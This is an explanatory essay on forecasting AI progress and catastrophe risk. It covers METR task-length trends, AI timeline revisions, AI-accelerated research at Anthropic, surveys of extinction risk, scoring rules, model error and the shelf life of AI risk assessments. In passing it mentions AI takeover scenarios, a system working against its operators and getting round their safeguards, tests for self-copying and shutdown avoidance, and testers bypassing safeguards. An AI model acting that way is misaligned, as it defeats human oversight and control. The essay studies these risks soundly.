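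LEAP's forecasts of AI have also become outdated quickly. In the survey of late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 percent of the problems on a hard programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert predicted. It did so by solving five of only 15 problems, and a result on so few problems is partly luck.

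In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the longest task length at 80 percent success that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so almost all the progress expected for the year had occurred with nearly eight months left.

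The experts' forecast for December was reasonable, since growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every 7 months, which is METR's long-run rate. Their longer forecast is harder to understand. The median expert gave an even chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, which would mean a doubling time of roughly 20 months. Progress might slow down, but the experts would need a reason to expect it to slow so sharply. For the same milestone, the superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

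Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, had a similar experience with the 50 percent measure. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the forecast already looked much too conservative by March, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

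Forecasters did better in a survey of 413 people about progress in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. So forecasters can sometimes predict benchmark results a year ahead. But people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better or worse than people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that such a test can't settle the dispute between them. One reason is that someone may expect human-level AI to take a long time because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, even if they don't expect scores to rise slowly.

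The combined revenue of AI companies can grow faster each year even if no single company's growth speeds up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold throughout. If two companies start with revenues of 9 and 1 and grow threefold and tenfold a year, respectively, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. A forecast of the total therefore depends on whether the faster-growing company can sustain its growth rate once it is the larger of the two.

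The effects of AI on work are further from anything forecasters have been able to test. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. In the previous survey, the two medians were 2060 and 2164. Some of the gap between the two dates may reflect a belief that employers will be slow to use machines that could do every job. But rewording a question without changing its definition can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, which suggests that many respondents have no settled view.

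### Dates that move both ways

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses humans. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, have an unusually long public record of forecasting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. The figures come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and, for April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

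| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In 2025 the dates moved later, partly because the group corrected its model and partly because progress was slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later revised that estimate to 75 percent. In April 2026, after new models did better than expected, the dates moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time of task length from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the task length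 at which he thought AI could replace a company's programmers, from three years of human work to one.

Even a good forecaster's probabilities should move when evidence arrives, in directions nobody can predict in advance, and these dates have moved both ways. The size of the moves is better evidence of the limits of foresight. Kokotajlo's median shifted by more than three years between early 2024 and early 2026, and the two men were about four years apart even when they used the same model and data.

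In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from task length was difficult partly because nobody knew what task length would be enough to replace human programmers, or whether any finite length would. They preferred a new method based on how much AI speeds up programmers' work, and their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

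### When AI speeds up AI research

All these extrapolations assume that the rate of progress either stays the same or changes in a known way. If AI does more of the research that improves AI, the rate depends on how good AI has become.

Between August and October 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the pace of its AI progress. They examined internal test scores and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5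 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research.

These figures are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

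Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project responded to METR's report five days later by moving their forecast dates earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

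METR's researchers estimated that AI progress was now 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. Either the model could not forecast this quantity three months ahead, or METR's estimate is too high. A forecaster who starts at 4 percent needs evidence that is 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't to reach even odds. METR's researchers may have seen evidence that strong, but most of it is missing from the public version.

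Lifland and colleagues checked their conclusion with several simpler calculations, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because some of the most important inputs come from inside one company. Other observers changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. According to Mother Jones, even most people who worry about extreme risks from AI think those risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

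The deeper disagreement is about whether AI speeds up the search for ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose future progress comes in steps, each of which doubles the speed of research, and the first step takes a year. If each step needs h times as much research as the one before, it takes h/2 times as long. The table shows the total time for three values of h.

| Research needed for each step | First two steps | First five steps | First ten steps |
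|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the previous step | 1.75 years | 3.1 years | 3.8 years |
| 2 times the previous step | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 2.5 times the previous step | 2.25 years | 8.2 years | 33 years |

In the top row the steps keep getting shorter, as in Lorenz's argument about eddies, and even an unlimited number of them would take only four years. In the bottom row progress slows down despite AI's help. Yet after two steps, the fastest and slowest cases are only six months apart. Using early data to distinguish them would require measuring progress more precisely than METR can at present.

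Real research would differ from this simple model in many ways. It needs chips for experiments as well as ideas, so making researchers twice as productive doesn't double the pace of progress if they have to wait for computing power. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But in a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it adds that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it isn't confident in its current view.

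### Foreseeing what an abler system will do

Even if forecasters knew when AI systems more capable than themselves would arrive, they would still have to predict what those systems would do. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made this problem famous in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that our existing models of the world would no longer apply once it arrived, because minds more capable than ours would be driving events.

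Unlike the horizon in weather forecasting, this one exists because the forecaster cannot work out what ideas the system will produce, so no amount of extra data would remove it. MacIntyre's argument about the wheel also applies here.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people can still predict something about the results of such a system's actions, even though they can't predict the exact actions. He gave the example of an amateur playing chess against a world champion. The amateur can't always predict the champion's moves, since anyone who could would play equally well, but can be almost certain of losing. Yudkowsky calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.

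Chess ratings put a number on it. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the standard formula for the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

In the Elo rating system, a gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 10/11, or 91 percent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 800 points gives 99 percent. A wider gap makes the result easier to predict, even though the weaker player understands less of how it comes about.

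Outcomes are easier to predict in chess than elsewhere. Players' ratings summarise many past games under the same rules, so they work much like a base rate, and everyone knows that the stronger player is trying to win. A new AI system may have no record on the kind of task in question, and its developers may be wrong about its aims. Someone who knows that a system is very capable, but not what it is trying to achieve, can't say which outcome it will bring about. Even knowing the aim may not be enough. A company told to expect higher profits, for example, would also want to know how the system meant to get them.

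Some limits hold no matter how capable a system is. A chess champion can't move a bishop along a row, and will usually lose to a competent player after giving up enough pieces at the start. No AI can get more energy out of a battery than the battery holds. People can also check some results they could never have foreseen. The first computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines, which Claude later cut to 76,000. A simple program can confirm that each line follows from the rules, so nobody had to predict any of them.

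Checking works in mathematics because mathematicians agreed long ago on what counts as a proof. It is much harder when a system has to run a business or advise a government, because people may disagree about what success means and take years to find out whether they achieved it. If such a system worked against its operators, they could expect it to find ways around their safeguards but could not predict what those ways would be.

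## How much can a probability of AI catastrophe tell us?

People who can't foresee what a more capable AI would do may still estimate the probability that it will cause a disaster. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the heads of leading AI companies have mentioned 10 to 25 percent in interviews, while Metaculus users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 percent. The reliability of these estimates matters because a government that put the risk at 10 percent would act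 very differently from one that put it at 0.001 percent.

### The case against the numbers

A forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to past cases, by deriving it from a theory, or by asking others to trust their judgment. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that all three defences fail for probabilities of human extinction caused by AI.

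A car insurer can estimate risk well enough from past cases, since choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by only 20 percent. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these provides evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that every event is unique to some degree, but think an AI catastrophe is far more unusual than the wars and political upheavals that forecasters normally deal with.

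Theory can make up for a lack of precedent when the system is purely physical. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a machine would need to match a human brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the machine.

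Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe have to rest on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call them guesses and suspect that they run high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of benchmark scores or economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

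Even plentiful data on past cases can fail to settle the chance of an extreme event. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal gives the example of a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a heavy-tailed pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But this extends the pattern seven orders of magnitude beyond the data, and the exponent, which sets how quickly the probability falls as death tolls rise, varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period studied. Over that range, an exponent of 3 gives a probability about 30 billion times smaller than an exponent of 1.5. There are far fewer data on deaths caused by AI than on deaths from terrorism, so past cases are an even weaker basis for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

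### Two groups that could not persuade each other

The XPT, the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on short-range questions, was the most elaborate attempt to improve on surveys. Participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period (a catastrophe) or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive (extinction). The table gives the medians, from a summary by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute.

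| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', but individual estimates differed far more. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to distinguish from it on the published chart.

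In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion materially moved neither side, even though participants had a financial incentive to persuade each other. Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views, since a forecaster risks less embarrassment when the answer is decades away. They note in support that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. A simpler explanation also fits, since these participants may expect little harm until AI is much more capable.

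Disagreement about when advanced AI would arrive doesn't explain most of the gap between the two groups. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered put it at 1 percent and the experts at 6 percent, compared with 0.225 and 2 percent without that assumption. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

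In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six people in that group lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the new attention that AI risk was getting from policymakers and the public.

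The groups agreed on more than these numbers suggest. Both saw a roughly 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being. They disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

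Much of this disagreement depends on the choice of reference class. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. One of the best tests the participants could find was whether evaluators would discover dangerous abilities in AI by 2030, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups. This strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the participants had studied the question for weeks and still had no agreed way to choose between the two comparisons.

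Members of the public may not have a stable estimate. In a survey quoted by titotal, college graduates gave a median of 2 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first mentioned some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for the answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a staff member of the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that experts have probably thought about the question before and may be harder to sway. Another commenter pointed out that 51 percent of the experts in the institute's tournament had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical.

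A record of accurate short-range forecasts might show whose long-run estimates to believe. In 2025, when 38 of the XPT's questions had answers, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their long-run risk estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-range skill may still matter, because 38 questions are too few to separate skill from luck reliably. By a rule of thumb from MacKay, if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, luck alone could easily put their average Brier scores 0.03 apart over 38 yes-or-no questions. But the record so far doesn't help us choose between estimates of 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

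The organisers also scored distant forecasts early by rewarding participants for predicting what other participants would say. The fifth who did this best gave lower median probabilities of extinction by 2100, at 0.24 percent among the experts and 0.088 percent among the superforecasters. However, Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts together. Their advantage may therefore reflect familiarity with each other's views more than foresight.

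Language models don't provide an independent estimate either. Kauk asked 241 of them the researchers' survey question. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Their close agreement probably reflects what people have written, including published surveys of experts.

### Can a track record expose an inflated forecast?

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that if a forecaster systematically overestimates rare dangers, the fault is "empirically undetectable" from any realistic record. Their thought experiment has two forecasters, F and G, and questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that under the log score, it would take about a hundred million questions for F to have a 95 percent chance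 of a better average score than G. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

These figures assume that F and G answer different questions, so chance differences in difficulty outweigh the effect of G's small fault. In a tournament, forecasters usually answer the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers to 99 percent of them, and their scores could differ only on the remaining 1 percent. Karger and colleagues rely on the same principle in ForecastBench. If one model beats another by a tiny constant amount on every question, comparing them question by question will reveal the difference, however much their scores vary between questions.

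The calculation for shared questions is short. When the true probability p is below 1 percent, F's expected advantage in log score is

p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99)

This averages 0.0025 for values of p between 0 and 1 percent. Since only one question in a hundred falls in that range, the average over all questions is 0.000025. For the Brier score, the expected advantage is (0.01 − p)², which averages about 0.00000033 over all questions. If the total difference in score roughly follows a bell curve, the number of questions needed is

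N = 1.645² × variance ÷ (average advantage)²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5 percent in one tail, and the variance is that of the difference in score on a single question.

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Variance of the difference | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Questions needed, different sets (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 10⁸ | about 10¹² |
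| Questions needed, same set | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| Questions needed, same set, all below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The Brier score needs slightly fewer questions than the log score. Its advantage per question is smaller, but so is the noise.

The bell curve is only a rough guide here because so few of the unlikely events would happen. Among 110,000 questions, about 1,100 would have a true probability below 1 percent, and only five or six of those events would occur. Correcting for this raises the totals to roughly 140,000 and 100,000. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) states a similar principle for forecasts of extreme values, that the effective sample size is the number of times the outcome lands in the tail, however many forecasts there are.

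A tournament could detect the fault with about a thousand well-chosen questions. Earthquake researchers already score many low-probability forecasts at once by dividing a region into small areas and scoring the forecast for each. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) warns that the worse of two forecasts can score better by chance, so researchers must estimate the uncertainty in the difference between their scores before ranking them.

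Large overestimates are even easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how anyone could choose between a forecaster who puts a risk at 1 percent and one who puts it at one in a million. If both applied their figures to 300 comparable, independent cases and nothing happened, the first forecaster's estimate would be in doubt, because a 1 percent risk would produce no events in 300 cases only 5 percent of the time. Distinguishing one in 100,000 from one in a million the same way would take about 300,000 cases.

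Ordinary tournaments ask too few questions about very unlikely events to test this. The XPT asked only 172 questions, and most questions about everyday politics have probabilities well above 1 percent. A single average can also hide skill at judging rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50 percent and 50 that have a base rate of 5 percent. Someone who predicts the rare events perfectly but only matches the base rate on the other questions gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. Someone with no skill on the rare events can get the same average by scoring about 0.20 on the common ones.

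Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction by AI against comparable past cases, because there are none, and if the extinction did happen, nobody would be left to score the forecast. A forecaster who proved accurate about a thousand unlikely earthquakes and bank failures would deserve some trust on rare events in general, but how much of that trust should carry over to AI depends on whether those events belong in the same reference class as an AI catastrophe.

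### The case for stating a number anyway

Defenders of such probabilities reply that people who refuse to give one usually have one in mind. "Negligible" and "speculative" are estimates too, but other people can't tell how low they are. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and has a one in ten chance of preventing a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.1 percent. A minister who accepts those figures but rejects the safeguard because the risk is too speculative is acting as if the chance were lower than that. Stating the number would let others challenge it, though it wouldn't make the number more accurate.

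Giving a probability also commits people to revising it by a definite amount when they see new evidence. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent, and thinks a certain warning sign is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, should move to about 5 percent when the sign appears. Changes in a forecast can be informative even when its exact level is doubtful. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But those forecasters were following troop movements over a few weeks, and they soon learned whether they were right.

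Narayanan and Kapoor raise two good objections to publishing probabilities of AI catastrophe. First, a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and a bare probability isn't a reason. Second, a number doesn't always make communication clearer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her own estimate of 15 percent optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that word for figures about a thousand times lower. Both are objections to publishing a number without its reasoning, and they have less force when the number comes with an argument others can examine.

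In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry put the risk at about 1 in 100. They had few shuttle flights to count from, but their estimate was close to the eventual rate of about 1 in 68 (two shuttles lost in 135 missions). This shows that expert judgment can be useful without good statistics, but the engineers knew the parts of a machine that already existed, and nobody has that kind of knowledge of a future AI system.

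If forecasters can't justify a probability of 10 percent, they can't justify 0.01 percent either. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk. A reader of their essay objected that this is also a forecast about AI catastrophe. The objection is fair, because their evidence supports "nobody knows" much better than it supports "the risk is low". They respond to the general worry that low estimates are unreliable too by putting the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. Price puts it on those who would dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it would do more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. A better probability would not settle this dispute, which is about what governments may justifiably do on such evidence.

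### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Very low probabilities have a problem of their own. A scientist who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance has shown only that this is the chance if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write this as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the probability of the disaster (X) if the argument is sound (A), and P(X | not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed.

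Suppose an argument puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion (10⁻⁹), but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed. Suppose also that the probability of catastrophe would be one in a thousand if it were flawed. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

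One flaw in a thousand is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. People also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

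Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists estimated the risk that it would create a form of matter able to convert the whole Earth into more of itself. They used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing one. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. It relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however high the risk.

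Tegmark and Bostrom then repaired the argument and found an even lower risk, under 10⁻¹² per year. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, so the correction is weakest in its estimate of P(X | not A), the risk given a flaw, which is usually a guess. If that risk were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example would be only 2 × 10⁻⁹. Narayanan and Kapoor make the related point that no model can be used to calculate the probability that it is itself wrong, so anyone who allows for this has to rely on judgment.

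A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions makes the correction smaller, since both would have to fail. Physicists took this approach for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. They also argued that any that didn't evaporate would probably behave in a way that made natural collisions a fair test of safety, and that dense stars would not have survived so long if such black holes were dangerous.

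Allowing for model error nearly always raises an extremely low estimate, because almost any other figure would be higher, and it lowers an estimate close to 100 percent for the same reason. It has little effect on moderate estimates. The added one-in-a-million in the example would turn 10 percent into 10.0001 percent. The correction matters a great deal for the XPT superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2030, which was one in a million. If their reasoning had a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk given a flaw were one in a thousand, the total would be about 11 in a million. If they had already allowed for their own mistakes, this correction would count them twice. Allowing for model error doesn't show whether 3 percent or 0.38 percent is closer to the truth for 2100.

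### What a range can honestly report

A single probability doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. Suppose a forecaster considers three values for a risk equally plausible: one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100. Reporting their average, about 0.34 percent, gives the best expected score, but that average is about 34 times the middle value. Another forecaster might also report 0.34 percent after counting thousands of similar cases, and a reader who saw only the number couldn't tell the two forecasts apart.

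One alternative to a single probability is an imprecise probability, which is a range containing every value that the evidence leaves open. For a coin that has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, the range might be 49 to 51 percent. For a visibly bent coin that nobody has tossed, it might be 10 to 90 percent. A single estimate of 50 percent for each coin would not show this difference in knowledge.

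Ranges also show how uncertainty builds up in an argument with several steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would do more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070. Hadshar lists the four probabilities behind his estimate, which are 65 percent that people would be able to build sufficiently capable systems, 80 percent that there would be strong incentives to use them, 40 percent that safe versions would be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, and 65 percent that some of the unsafe ones would cause harm on that scale. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the four gives the overall estimate of 14 percent. If each could be 15 percentage points higher or lower, the product could be anywhere from 4 to 33 percent.

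The ends of that range require all four errors to point the same way. They could, because someone who is too gloomy about one step may well be too gloomy about the rest. The steps can also be linked. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won, and titotal suggests that Silver's mistake was to overlook that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next.

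A confidence interval around a survey's median shows how much the median might have differed if other similar people had answered, not how far it is from the truth. With enough respondents it becomes very narrow, even if all of them are guessing. The spread of individual answers is more informative, but it can still miss the truth if everyone shares the same mistake.

Another approach replaces the single probability with two numbers for each outcome. "Possibility" measures how plausible the outcome remains, and "necessity" measures how certain the evidence makes it. *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (2024) tests this approach on forecasts of ozone pollution. An AI catastrophe could have a high possibility and a necessity near zero, meaning that nobody has ruled it out or shown that it will happen. A probability of 5 percent doesn't convey this. However, the two numbers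 don't show whether the outcome is more like a 1 percent risk or a 30 percent one, and researchers still need a way to evaluate such forecasts.

A range is useful only if the person giving it can defend both ends. A range of 0 to 100 percent is always correct but uninformative. Anyone who puts the upper end for extinction by 2100 at 0.01 percent has to explain why so many specialists who gave 3 percent or more are mistaken, while anyone who puts the lower end at 50 percent has to defend a long chain of steps, each of which must be very likely. Informed people's estimates currently run from below 0.1 percent to above 10 percent. This range describes opinion rather than a measured risk, and no tested method can currently narrow it.

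Some parts of the question can be estimated more precisely. Evaluators can test whether a current model helps novices with a particular laboratory task, and forecasters can build a track record of predicting which abilities the next models will have. But these results narrow the overall range only as far as people agree on how they bear on catastrophe, and the sceptical and concerned groups in the 2023 study mostly disagreed about that. With a range of 0.1 to 10 percent, the expected damage is a hundred times greater at the top than at the bottom, so anyone choosing a policy needs a decision rule that doesn't depend on a single figure.

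## How long does an AI risk assessment stay valid?

A test of what a current AI model can do is firmer evidence than a probability of extinction, but it goes out of date. Carpenter and colleagues cite an exercise that RAND published in 2024, in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. A year later, several developers could no longer rule out that their newest models would help novices build biological weapons. RAND may have been right about the models its teams used, but it would have been a mistake to keep relying on the result after better models came out.

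### What an assessment should state

An AI risk assessment needs stated limits, because the claim "This model is safe" gives readers no way to tell when it no longer holds. The assessment should name the systems and uses it covers, the assumptions behind its conclusion, the evidence for each assumption, and the events that would void it. The certificate from a British car's annual roadworthiness test has similar limits. It covers a fixed list of parts on one car and expires after twelve months.

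Suppose a developer concludes that its chatbot adds little to a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. That conclusion covers one model, used through the developer's own service with its safeguards on, and might depend on three assumptions.

| Assumption | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't guide a novice through the laboratory work | A trial comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet | A new version, or new tools that make the same model more useful |
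| The safeguards stop nearly all dangerous requests | Attempts by hired testers to get past them | A published way round them, or a fault in the filter |
| Nobody else can run the model | An audit of the developer's security | Theft or publication of the weights |

If one of these fails, the developer can no longer rely on the conclusion. It may not notice the failure, so the assessment also needs a date for redoing it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap led the company to raise its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Any assessment that assumed those classifiers were working had been unsound for months.

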